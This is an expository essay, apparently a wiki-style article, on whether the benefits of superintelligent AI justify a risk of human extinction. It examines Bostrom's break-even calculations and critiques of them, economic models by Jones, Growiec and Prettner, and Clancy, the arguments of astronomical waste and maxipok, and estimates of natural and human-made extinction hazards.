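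Bostrom concludes that, other things equal, people who are old, sick, poor or miserable should want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. They have less to lose and more to gain, and those near death cannot wait for better odds. He notes that people in poor countries have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though they are younger, because the difference in life expectancy outweighs the difference in age.

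He then adds an argument from prioritarianism, the view that a benefit of a given size matters more when it goes to someone worse off. This is separate from the diminishing value of life-years. A hundred dollars usually does more good for a poor person than for a rich one, but a prioritarian would prefer to help the poor person even if both would benefit equally. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, and they gain most from an early launch, the best launch date is earlier.

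The argument depends on the worst off receiving the benefits. If only one person in ten gets the life of 1,400 years and the rest still have 40, average remaining life after success is 176 years, so the break-even risk for the population is still 77%. But nine people in ten would be risking death without gaining anything, so their own break-even risk is zero. If the poor were the ones left out, a prioritarian would oppose the launch. Bostrom acknowledges that some countries and individuals might gain more than others, but doesn't examine that question in the paper.

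It is also unclear whether the old are worse off than the young, since they have fewer years left but have already had more. Bostrom tests whether years already lived should weaken a person's claim by imagining a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 of a genetic condition. One dose of a treatment would let either of them live to 50. The younger patient does not seem to have a stronger claim just for having lived less. If claims depend on total lifespan, the two are equal. By that standard, the worst-off people in rich countries may be those aged around 80, since the young may benefit from decades of medical progress. Giving extra weight to people with short total lives would then also favour an early launch, at least in those countries.

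### The full cup

Bostrom calls the opposing view the "full cup". On this view, dying before about seventy is bad, but living much longer adds little, just as a full cup gains nothing from more pouring.

If years after seventy are worth nothing, most of the benefit of a very long life disappears. If a 30-year-old can expect to live 37 of the 40 years before seventy without superintelligence, and all 40 with it, the break-even risk is 1 − 37/40, or 7.5%. A 75-year-old has already had a full life, so they neither gain nor lose on life-years alone. Young people now count as the worse off because they might die before seventy, so a prioritarian has to give more weight to their interest in waiting. Better lives could still justify a large risk. If success doubled the value of each of those 40 years, the 30-year-old's break-even risk would rise to 54%.

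Bostrom rejects the full-cup view. He thinks it seems plausible because old age now brings pain, illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites *Health Values of Hospitalized Patients 80 Years or Older* (1998), in which Tsevat, Dawson, Wu and colleagues asked patients how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. Patients still alive a year later would give up even less.

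These answers are good evidence that life after 80 can matter a lot to the person living it, but they don't show that a six-hundredth year would matter as much as a sixtieth. They also weaken the other half of Bostrom's case. A patient who would give up at most one month in twelve for perfect health values a year of illness at eleven-twelfths of a healthy year or more. For that patient, better health alone would make a year at most about 9% more valuable, far less than the doubling or tenfold increase in the table of break-even risks. An increase that large would have to come from other improvements in people's lives.

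### What existing people want

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom first objects that the paper leaves out future generations, which were central to Bostrom's earlier work. He calls the paper's stated limit to existing people a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown the conclusions as mere results of a calculation, even though Bostrom chose to publish this analysis and postpone the impersonal one.

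This has limited force as a criticism of the calculation. Philosophers routinely work out what follows from a view they do not hold, and the restriction to existing people is in the paper's title. But Bostrom does not always keep to that restriction. In the conclusion, he writes that the "appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence is surgery, without adding that it is appropriate only if nobody but existing people counts, though he also writes there that the analysis supports no particular policy.

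Some of his online critics apply the same reasoning to earlier generations. Imagine a medieval society whose members have 25 years left on average. An alchemist offers them an elixir with a 2% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years and a 98% chance of killing everyone. Drinking it raises their life expectancy to 28 years, so under the go/no-go model they should drink it, even though almost certainly nobody would live after them. A defender of the person-affecting view can answer that people who never exist are not harmed. Anyone who still thinks drinking it would be terrible has a reason to give future people some weight.

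Haggstrom's second objection applies even if only existing people count. Many of them care about what happens after they die, as well as the length and quality of their own lives. He suspects that few ordinary people would say they'd accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. He offers no survey, but the guess is plausible. In the go/no-go model, a person who refuses a 1% risk must have γ above 0.997, which means 1,360 extra years are worth almost nothing to them. It seems more likely that they care about things the model omits.

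Bostrom does consider people's concern for each other. An old person may want a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, but a young person may want an earlier one for the sake of their grandparents, and he thinks the two roughly cancel out. This argument does not cover a wish for humanity to continue. In the online discussion, Bostrom agreed that people have this wish, and said it belongs in the analysis of extinction risk that he had set aside.

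How much this omission matters depends on the value of extra years. Suppose a person values humanity's survival as much as the rest of their own life, and humanity will survive unless the gamble fails. Refusing is then worth 40 years of their life plus another 40 for humanity's survival, and success is worth 1,400 plus 40. The break-even risk is 1 − 80/1,440, or 94%, barely lower than before. If their γ is 0.9, the same concern for humanity lowers the break-even risk from 30% to about 18%.

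People disagree about how strong this concern is. Those who think it weak point to falling birth rates and to how little governments spend on the distant future compared with what they spend on current citizens. Others point out that governments plan for nuclear waste over centuries, and that most politicians would regard universal infertility as a catastrophe even if everyone now alive stayed happy. Both sides could be right, since a person can care far less about future generations than about their own children and still be horrified by the thought that there will be no future generations. Haggstrom also complains that the paper does not address whether people would have to consent to the gamble.

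### One chance that everyone dies, or many separate deaths

Footnote 21 of the paper led to a different objection. The model's probability of doom normally means the chance that AI kills everyone, but Bostrom adds in the footnote that it could more generally mean the expected fraction of the population that dies.

One critic applies this reasoning to a policy that would certainly kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. If the victims are chosen at random, each person can expect 42 more years, the same as in the gamble with a 97% chance that everyone dies. Most people would find the policy monstrous. But anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the gamble, because the roughly 240 million survivors could continue the human race. The critic concludes that the gamble must be monstrous too.

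Bostrom replied that the go/no-go model was not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, only that going ahead raises life expectancy at any risk up to that level, under assumptions that leave out the diminishing value of life-years and the distribution of benefits. That describes the calculation fairly, but Bostrom headed the table of results "Acceptable AI-risk" and wrote in the abstract that high probabilities of catastrophe are "often worth accepting". The critic's comparison also applies to any lower risk that is acceptable under a more elaborate model.

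He gave two further reasons for treating the cases differently. The first is that killing a random part of the population may be worse than allowing technological progress to continue, even if the consequences are equally good or bad. This distinction is reasonable, but it gives less support to the people who would launch the system, since they would be creating the danger themselves. The second is that a lottery gives people equal chances but very unequal outcomes, and some egalitarians care about the outcomes. They have a reason to prefer the gamble, because everybody lives or dies together.

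The same comparison works at a much lower risk. With about eight billion people alive, a 10% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of a random 10% both mean about 800 million expected deaths. Each person has a 10% chance of dying in both cases, and the same odds of living the same number of years. The two are therefore equally bad for each person's lifespan, even if the value of extra years isn't proportional to their number. A theory that only adds up individual prospects must rank them as equal.

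They are less alike for a parent with two children who wants to know what will happen to the whole family:

| | 10% chance that everyone dies | A random 10% of people die |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that all three die | 10% | 0.1% |
| Chance that at least one dies | 10% | 27% |

A parent should prefer the separate deaths if they most want someone in the family to survive, but the single gamble if they most fear bereavement. Someone who cares only about existing people could therefore think the certain loss of 10% is worse, since it would leave most survivors in mourning, while the single gamble offers a 90% chance that nobody is killed.

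There are two reasons to prefer the separate deaths. First, people want to avoid large disasters out of proportion to the number of deaths. Second, losing a tenth of the population would be terrible, but it would return the population to roughly its size in 2015, and later generations could still be born, which would be impossible if everyone died.

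## How economists weigh growth against extinction

Bostrom's highest break-even risks come from longer lives. Economists more often measure the benefit of a new technology by how much more people could consume. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023; journal version, *The AI Dilemma*, 2024) uses two small models to examine how much risk of extinction that benefit could justify. In both models, a benevolent planner makes the choice for everyone, aiming to maximise total expected welfare.

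The answer depends heavily on curvature in consumption (γ), which measures how fast extra consumption loses value. When γ is 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. When γ is above 1, each doubling adds less than the one before, and utility is bounded because it approaches a ceiling. Bostrom's curvature in life-years is a separate parameter. Jones does not include it, so a person's second century counts as much as their first, apart from ordinary discounting.

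### Running the AI until life is too valuable to risk

In the first model, society runs an advanced AI for T years. Each year of use raises consumption by g and carries a chance δ that humanity dies out. After T years, consumption per person has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). To keep the mathematics short, Jones lets all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, after which survivors consume the same amount for ever. If extinction has a utility of 0 and u(c) is the utility of a year lived at consumption c, the planner chooses T to maximise

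e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

The size of the population and the discount rate don't affect the choice, because they multiply the gain and the loss equally.

One more year of AI adds a fraction g to consumption but brings a chance δ of losing everything. To compare the two, the planner needs the value of a year of life in years of consumption:

v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar, so the bottom line is what a year's consumption would be worth if every dollar mattered only as much as the last one. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as δ × v(c) is less than g. Society should therefore stop when

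v(c) = g/δ

The value of a year of life, divided by annual consumption per person, gives v, which starts at about 6. What Americans will pay to avoid small risks of death implies that the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left is worth about $10 million. (Someone who pays $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death values their life at $10 million.) That is about $250,000 per year of life, or roughly six times consumption per person, which is around $40,000 a year. As people get richer, v rises because they have more to lose by dying and an extra dollar means less to them. A society that takes the risk at first will therefore reach a point where it should stop.

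Jones assumes the AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years. He tries yearly extinction risks of 1% and 2%, and says he made both figures up.

With log utility and a 1% yearly risk, g/δ is 10, so society should continue until v has risen from 6 to 10. Each rise of 1 in v requires consumption to grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7, so consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years. The chance of surviving that long is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so continuing means accepting a 1 in 3 chance of extinction. For comparison, American income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870.

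If growth (g) is 10% a year and the yearly risk (δ) is 2%, g/δ is only 5. A year of life is already worth 6, so society should stop at once. The two values are equal when the risk is 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year. Nobody can estimate the risk precisely enough to say whether it is above or below 1.7%.

The planner becomes much more cautious as γ, the curvature of utility, increases. With γ = 2, the value of a year of life rises almost in proportion to consumption and reaches 10 when consumption has grown by only 57%. At a 1% yearly risk, society should run the AI for 4.5 years and accept a total risk of 4%. With γ = 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2%.

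Under log utility, the stopping rule oddly implies that the lower the yearly risk, the higher the total risk the planner accepts, which Jones does not discuss. The total risk is 1 − e^(−(1 − 6δ/g)). At a yearly risk of 0.5%, the planner would run the AI for 140 years and accept a 50% chance of extinction. As the yearly risk approaches zero, the total approaches 63%, because the planner uses a safer technology for so much longer. With γ = 2, the total never exceeds about 5.4%, whatever the growth rate and the yearly risk, so the planner's caution in that case doesn't depend on the invented figures.

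### Why log utility allows the gamble

Jones gives death a utility of 0 and, in the log case, gives a year of life at today's consumption a utility of 6. Extinction is therefore a finite loss, and a large enough gain can outweigh it. The Kelly criterion also uses a logarithm, but it rules out staking everything because it makes zero wealth infinitely bad. Jones's model differs because it doesn't treat extinction as a life with zero consumption.

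Under log utility, life has a utility of 0 when consumption falls to e^(−6) of its present level, or about $100 a year, so the planner is indifferent between death and living on that amount. The planner would accept a 1 in 3 chance of extinction but refuse any gamble with even a tiny chance of leaving people alive with zero consumption.

Assigning death a finite value is reasonable, since people accept small risks of dying for money and convenience every day. But the evidence for the figure of 6 comes from those small risks. The only basis for applying it to a 1 in 3 chance of extinction is expected utility theory, which assumes that a risk a thousand times larger is a thousand times worse.

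The figure is also for an average American. Jones points out that poor people have more to gain from growth than rich people and would accept larger gambles. Under log utility, someone who consumes a tenth as much as the average American values a year of life at 3.7 times their own annual consumption. If running the AI carried a 2% yearly risk, the average American would stop at once, but this person would run it for 13 years, with a total risk of 23%.

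The same comparison gives an absurd result at γ = 2. With parameter values that fit the average American, it implies that a year of life is worse than death for anyone who consumes less than about $5,700 a year, which would include a large share of the world's population. A planner for the whole world would need a different utility function.

### A ceiling on what wealth can buy

The second model replaces the yearly danger with a single transition risk when society adopts the AI. The break-even risk is again 1 − A/B, where A is welfare without AI and B is welfare if the AI succeeds. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once. The death rate either stays at 1% or halves, so that people live for 200 years on average. The planner also discounts future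 welfare by 1% a year, after allowing for births. Jones finds these break-even risks:

| Curvature in consumption (γ) | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption, deaths halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

If γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption gives infinite utility, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values of γ above 1.

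The row for γ = 2 is easy to reproduce. If present consumption is 1, the utility of a year is 7 − 1/c. A year is worth 6 now, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. Discounting and deaths together reduce the weight on future utility by 2% a year, so infinite wealth, which would hold utility at 7, gives a total of 7/0.02, or 350. Without AI, consumption grows at 2% a year, and the total is 350 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02), or 325. Infinite wealth is worth only 25 more than ordinary growth, and the break-even risk is 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%. Growth of 10% a year gives a total of about 342, which is about two-thirds of that gain.

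Halving the death rate raises the break-even risk far more than faster growth does, because the model limits utility per year but not the number of years. Future welfare is discounted by 1.5% a year instead of 2%, so a constant utility of 7 adds up to about 467. With 10% growth the total is 458, and the break-even risk is 1 − 325/458, or 29%. An AI that halved the death rate and left growth at 2% would still have a break-even risk of about 26%, five times that of an AI that brought 10% growth and no change in mortality. Jones explains that mortality gains are "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, whereas consumption affects welfare only through a bounded utility function.

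The ceiling is an assumption about how much wealth can improve life, and it conflicts with Bostrom's tables, in which life could become two or ten times as good. With γ = 2 and a starting value of 6, the best possible year is only 17% better than the average American's year today. Economists infer γ from choices about ordinary goods and risks, which may be a poor guide to a world that offers things no amount of money can buy now. Someone who expects life to become twice as good has to reject either the ceiling or the idea that the improvement consists of more consumption.

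### Discounting the future less

If the death rate stays the same, caring more about the future makes the planner more cautious. Jones lowers the discount rate after births from 1% to −0.45%, so the weight on future welfare falls by 0.55% a year instead of 2%. With γ = 2, the break-even risk for infinite consumption drops from 7.1% to 3.1%. As the rate at which the weight falls approaches zero, so does the acceptable risk, because extinction would forfeit an endless future in which ordinary growth would bring welfare close to its ceiling anyway.

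If AI also halves the death rate, lower discounting instead raises the break-even risk, from 30% to 91%. The weight on future welfare then falls by only 0.05% a year with AI, compared with 0.55% without it, so a constant level of welfare adds up to eleven times as much.

Population growth accounts for much of that result. If the planner does not discount the future, the numbers correspond to a population that shrinks by 0.55% a year without AI and by 0.05% with it. The planner is then gambling to escape a slow decline towards extinction. Jones answers that longer lives can justify a large risk without assuming a shrinking population. If the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles their lifespans, the population eventually doubles, and a planner who doesn't discount would accept a risk of up to 50%. This supports his point, although 50% is far below 91%.

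But people might have fewer children when they live longer. If births fell in step with deaths, the population would stay on its old path and longer lives would add nothing to total life-years. On an impersonal view that counts only this total, the break-even risks would then be the same as without longer lives, and would approach zero without discounting. A person-affecting view counts only existing people, so a fall in births doesn't change the result. A planner who takes this view and doesn't discount would accept a risk of about 52% for infinite consumption and a doubled lifespan, if γ is 2. The case for risking extinction to gain longer lives is therefore much more secure on a person-affecting view.

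A higher risk of extinction from AI would be worth taking if AI also prevented other causes of extinction. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that everyone dies from some other cause. With γ = 2, infinite consumption and the original discounting, the break-even risk is 7.3% if AI leaves this hazard in place and 11.7% if AI removes it.

### A much stricter planner

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach far more cautious conclusions. (P(doom) is an informal name for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similar catastrophe.) They assume consumption grows by 1.75% a year without advanced AI, and consider growth of 5% to 40% if AI takes over the main decisions in the economy. In their central case, AI brings 30% growth, the discount rate is 3%, and γ is 1.5, a value they consider realistic. The planner would then accept an immediate risk of extinction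 only below 0.28%.

They also model dangers that arrive later. If AI were certain to end humanity on a known date, the planner in the central case would still build it as long as that date was at least 196 years away. With log utility, 42 years of rapid growth would be enough. If the yearly risk kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner in the central case would never build the AI.

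Their figure of 0.28% looks like strong support for caution, but most of it comes from the value they give to life. They set utility at zero for consumption at the subsistence level, and their results for log utility imply that consumption now is about 47,000 times that level. At γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 for Jones. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, that would be about $17 million for each year of life. If their model starts from a value of 6 instead, with everything else unchanged, it gives the figures in the last column:

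| Curvature in consumption (γ) | Accepted risk in Growiec and Prettner | Accepted risk if a year of life is worth 6 years of consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

The recalculated figures are close to those from Jones's second model, which at γ = 1.5 gives a break-even risk of about 10% for 10% growth and 17% for infinite consumption. A ceiling on utility therefore has the same effect in both papers, and they differ mainly in how close people already are to it. The American evidence supports the lower value of life, although it comes from people's choices about small risks to themselves.

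The effect of patience also depends on the curvature of the utility function. With log utility and 30% growth, lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the accepted risk from 45% to 88%, because the gains in utility keep growing forever. At γ = 1.5, the same change lowers the accepted risk from 0.28% to 0.08%, contrary to Growiec and Prettner's statement that a more patient population would tolerate a higher immediate risk.

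In both papers, γ describes how reluctant people are to let their consumption vary from year to year and also how much risk of extinction they will accept for a richer future. Growiec and Prettner warn that the first might be a poor guide to the second. Neither paper's break-even figures account for the option of making the gamble safer first. However, Jones says delay could be best while the risk is still falling, and Growiec and Prettner argue for spending much more on safety.

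### Pausing science for a year

In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) considers the smaller, more ordinary gamble of letting science continue as usual instead of pausing it for one year. Science makes people richer and healthier, but he expects it will also enable small groups to engineer deadly viruses. Once they can, what he calls the "time of perils" begins, and everyone faces an extra chance d of dying each year. A pause would delay the start of this period by a year.

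Clancy uses log utility and assigns death a value of 0 and a year of healthy life a value of 2. In his main model, the dangers begin in 15 years, but the benefits of a year's research take 74 years to reach the average person, because discoveries need about 20 years to become technologies and those technologies need another 54 to spread around the world. Pausing research for a year would eventually leave incomes 0.25% lower than otherwise. He also discounts the future by 2% a year to reflect the chance that the world changes so much that past trends are no longer a guide.

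A simplified version shows how the two sides compare. A parent cares about one child and one grandchild, whose lives each have the value U. A year of science exposes both of them to an extra year of danger, at a cost of 2dU, but its benefits come late enough that only the grandchild receives them. A 0.25% rise in income makes the grandchild's life about 0.125% better (0.0025/2), and better health adds another 0.26%. The pause and the status quo are equally good when

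2d = 0.125% + 0.26%

so d is about 0.2%. The two full models give about 0.15% and 0.13%, the second with a more realistic account of how health improves. A risk of 0.15% is equivalent to pandemics that kill half of humanity once every 320 years.

For the actual danger, Clancy draws on a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, debated with biosecurity experts. Both groups' forecasts imply a rise in mortality well below the break-even level, so if extinction were impossible, science should continue. Once extinction is possible, the answer depends on how much the future is worth. The last two rows show the value above which a pause is better, measured in years of the whole world's present welfare:

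| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chance of death each year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Chance of extinction each year | 0.00016% | 0.023% |
| Break-even value of the future, simple health model | 91,000 years | 472 years |
| Break-even value of the future, realistic health model | 19,000 years | 95 years |

These thresholds are roughly the value of a year of science divided by the yearly chance of extinction. In the realistic health model, a year of science is worth only 8 to 11 days of the world's present welfare, partly because the benefits are distant and Clancy discounts them. If the experts are right, that year also brings a 1 in 4,400 chance of losing the entire future. Anyone who expects humanity to flourish for a few more centuries, and counts those centuries without discounting them, should then prefer the pause. If the superforecasters are right, only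 someone who expects tens of thousands of such years should prefer it.

The same point can be made with a discount rate. Suppose incomes keep growing by 1% a year and the population stays constant. On the experts' forecast and the realistic health model, people who discount future welfare by less than about 1.4% a year should favour the pause. On the superforecasters' forecast, the rate would have to be below 0.05% a year to justify the pause.

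Clancy finds that several other assumptions matter much less. If the dangers could begin next year instead of in 15 years, the break-even mortality falls only from 0.15% to 0.13%. If a year of better science also made the dangerous period slightly less deadly, the future would have to be about 17% more valuable before a pause became the better choice. However, the result depends decisively on whether the knowledge needed for engineered pandemics is already available. If it is, a pause cannot postpone them and only delays the benefits of science.

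### Which conclusions hold up

The results for log utility are the most fragile, because a modest change in the yearly risk or in γ can overturn them.

For γ well above 1, the claim that wealth alone cannot justify a very large risk is much more stable. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, doubling the value of a year of life from 6 to 12 lowers the break-even risk from 7.1% to 3.8%, and halving it to 3 raises the risk to 12.5%. With γ = 1.5, the same changes give a range from about 10% to 27%. All these figures are far below Bostrom's 97%, but most people would still consider it reckless to take a 27% risk of extinction.

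The curvature of the utility function matters only when the promised gain is large. Clancy uses log utility, which permits enormous gambles in the other two papers, and still finds that a pause could be the better choice under the experts' forecast. A 0.25% rise in income is worth little under any plausible utility function, so his result depends on the chance of extinction and the value of the future. Raising his value for a year of life from 2 to 6 would lower the break-even mortality in the simplified version only from about 0.19% to 0.15%, because most of the benefit of science comes from better health.

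Jones's models, like Bostrom's count of life-years, treat a chance of extinction as no worse than the same expected number of separate deaths, a simplification Jones acknowledges. Treating extinction as worse than that would lower every break-even risk in his models, including those for longer lives.

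## The case for delay to protect future generations

Bostrom's break-even risk of 97% counts only people alive today. If everyone who might ever live counts equally, the break-even risk can fall to about one in a million. In Jones's model, lowering the discount rate while leaving the death rate unchanged also made the planner more cautious.

### What a delay costs

Bostrom himself made the best-known argument for this conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which begins with a calculation that seems to favour haste. Suppose people will one day settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours and has about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support ten billion people, every second of delay prevents more than ten trillion possible lives. Bringing settlement forward by one second would then do more good than almost any charity.

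The phrase "astronomical waste" originally meant this loss from delay, but according to the wiki entry *Astronomical waste*, writers now usually use it to mean the loss from extinction. Bostrom argues that the loss from extinction is far greater, because galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent would last years or decades. He concludes that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

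He does not give the arithmetic, but it can be reconstructed. Suppose a settled civilisation would produce the same value every year until a fixed end T years from now. A delay of d years loses a fraction d/T of the total. If the chance of getting there is s, and waiting raises it by 0.01, then waiting is better when

(s + 0.01) × (T − d) > s × T

which rearranges to

d < 0.01 × T/(s + 0.01)

The right-hand side is at least 1% of T, because s + 0.01 cannot exceed 1. For a future of a billion years, that is 10 million years, so Bostrom's figure is correct. If the chance of survival is 50%, the acceptable delay rises to about 20 million years.

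The number of people per star makes no difference, since it multiplies the cost of delay and the cost of extinction equally. What matters is how long the future would last. These figures assume that survival is otherwise almost certain:

| Length of the future | Delay worth accepting to cut risk by one percentage point | Extra risk worth accepting to avoid a 50-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion years | 10 million years | 1 in 20 million |
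| 1 million years | 10,000 years | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10,000 years | 100 years | 1 in 200 |
| 1,000 years | 10 years | 1 in 20 |

The case for caution therefore doesn't depend on humanity settling other galaxies. Someone who expects humanity to last another 10,000 years on Earth should still wait a century to remove a 1% risk of extinction.

Bostrom says the argument also works for any view on which value adds up across people and a good counts the same whenever it occurs, not just for utilitarianism. He thinks it could still hold if the future were discounted, but only at a tiny rate. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a one-percentage-point cut in risk is worth a delay of only about one year.

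### Maxipok

Under Bostrom's matching rule of thumb, which he calls maxipok, people acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He stated the rule in *Existential Risks* (2002) and restated it in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013).

Someone who follows maxipok compares options by their total risk and almost ignores their other benefits. In Bostrom's go/no-go model, the prize is an extra 1,360 years of life for each of eight billion people, or about 11 trillion years in total. But if humanity would otherwise last a billion years with a population of ten billion, extinction would destroy 10¹⁹ years of life, and the break-even risk falls from 97% to about one in 900,000.

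This assumes that humanity's long future would be equally good whether or not people took the gamble now. Never taking it might make that future worse. If people need the technology to reach most of their potential, banning it permanently would itself be an existential catastrophe. Under maxipok, it can be right to delay such a technology, but not to give it up.

Bostrom wrote in 2003 that a utilitarian who counts everyone, including future people, should always choose safety over speed, but that one with a person-affecting view must weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that people now alive will die of old age during the delay. His 2026 paper works out this trade-off in detail.

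### When waiting is more dangerous

Maxipok favours delay only if delay lowers the total risk. Let p₀ be the transition risk of acting now, p₁ the transition risk of acting after d years, and h the chance each year that humanity dies out while it waits. Waiting is safer when

(1 − h)^d × (1 − p₁) > 1 − p₀

Suppose that 50 years of safety work would reduce the transition risk from 10% to 5%. Waiting is then safer if h, the yearly risk of extinction while waiting, is below about 0.11%, or roughly 1 in 925. The best date to act also depends on how quickly the transition risk falls. The 62 million people who die each year still matter on this view, but the years they lose are negligible compared with the years that future generations could live.

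### Natural hazards

The firmest estimates of h concern natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) inferred a limit on the natural extinction rate from how long humans have survived. If the chance of extinction is a constant μ each year, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Modern humans have existed for at least 200,000 years. They would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long at a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, and a 10% chance at 1 in 87,000. The genus *Homo* is about two million years old, and a yearly risk of 1 in 870,000 would have given it a 10% chance of surviving that long.

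The probability that the true risk is higher than the limit may differ from the 10%, because it also depends on how plausible each level of risk seemed before anyone looked at the fossils. But natural risks much above 1 in 14,000 a year are very hard to reconcile with the evidence.

Only survivors can look back, so a long record of survival could be due to luck. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors tested this by modelling the time a species needs before it can study its own past. In their simplest model, where this ability can arise by chance in any year, the limits on the extinction rate rise by less than a factor of two, however unlikely the ability is to arise. When extinction is frequent, the few species that acquire the ability in time must do so early, so they look back on a short history.

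The objection would succeed if the ability always took nearly 200,000 years to develop. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find that implausible, partly because people in some parts of Africa made art and advanced tools more than 100,000 years before these became widespread in Europe. The limits also fit the history of other species. Even the highest standard fossil estimate of the mammal extinction rate is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year.

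Natural hazards therefore give little reason to hurry. Even a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 would add less than 0.4% over 50 years. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord, who co-wrote the paper, gives a much lower natural risk of 1 in 10,000 per century. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) links his estimate to the 2,000 centuries that humanity has survived. At the 10% standard, that record alone supports an upper limit of only about 1 in 870 per century, but the longer record of the genus gives about 1 in 8,700, close to Ord's figure.

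These limits cover only dangers that have stayed the same or declined. In *Extinction of the human species* (2025), ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that modern civilisation has weaknesses that earlier humans did not have. A disease that would once have died out locally can now spread by plane. Still, natural disease would carry a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of extinction only if modern conditions had made it at least 14 times as dangerous as the weakest limit allows.

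### Hazards that people create

People have lived with nuclear weapons for only about 80 years, so their survival so far is weak evidence about the risk. Snyder-Beattie and his co-authors offer a rough illustration. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". On the assumption that one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, even his lower figure implies a 1 in 3,000 risk of extinction that year, more than four times the highest natural limit.

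In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates the total risk of existential catastrophe over the next century at about 1 in 6. His estimates include 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human goals, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 for climate change and 1 in 1,000,000 for asteroids. He intends these figures to be the right order of magnitude, and says each could easily be three times too high or too low. In *The Precipice revisited* (2024), he judges that climate risk has since fallen, while the risk of nuclear war has risen since Russia invaded Ukraine.

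These numbers are much less certain than the limit on natural risk. A 2008 survey of risk experts gave a similar total, a 19% chance of extinction by 2100, but ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins point out that those answers were subjective too. They also report that the philosopher David Thorstad considers Ord's figures for climate change and engineered pandemics too high. A 1 in 30 risk per century, or about 0.034% a year, is close to the biosecurity experts' forecast in Clancy's paper but about 200 times the superforecasters'.

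More than half of Ord's one-in-six risk per century comes from AI itself, so anyone deciding whether to build advanced AI should not count all of it as background hazard. One in six per century is about 0.18% a year, which is above the 0.11% threshold in the earlier example and would make a 50-year wait seem more dangerous than acting now. Without AI, and assuming the risks are independent, the remainder is about 7.4% per century, or 0.077% a year, and waiting is safer. If that remainder were three times as large, acting now would be safer. Ord's estimates are too uncertain to settle the choice unless delay would reduce the transition risk by much more than five percentage points.

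### If the danger never passes

Thorstad also argues that a high risk of extinction makes the future less valuable if the risk persists. Suppose each century that humanity survives is worth v, and the chance of extinction in every century is r. The expected value of the future is

v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v × (1 − r)/r

If r is one in six, people could expect only about 500 more years on average, so they would not be risking a billion-year future. A gamble that gave them the equivalent of ten extra years would be worth an extinction risk of about 2%, compared with one in 100 million if the future were sure to last a billion years.

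Eliminating this century's risk would add exactly v, the value of one century, whether the risk per century, r, is one in six or one in 10,000. When r is higher, there is more risk to remove, but people are also less likely to survive the centuries that follow, and these two effects cancel out.

Many people who worry about existential risk believe that the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is one in six in this century and the next, and then drops to a permanent lower level. A one-point cut in this century's risk would then be worth:

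| Risk per century after the dangerous period | Value of a one-point cut in this century's risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 6 (no drop) | 6 years |
| 1 in 100 | 84 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8,300 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 8.3 million years |

The third row uses Ord's estimate of natural risk. People would have to make the total risk about a thousand times smaller than this estimate to get close to Bostrom's 10 million years. AlterNet reports that Ord thinks humanity may eventually strengthen its defences against natural threats, but nobody can know whether it could strengthen them that much.

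The table also assumes that every century is equally valuable. If people spread outward through space at a constant speed, the volume they occupied would grow with the cube of time. If value grew at the same rate, then under a permanent risk of one in six per century, the expected value of the future would be about 5,400 times that of the first century, instead of five times. This is still far below the value of a billion years.

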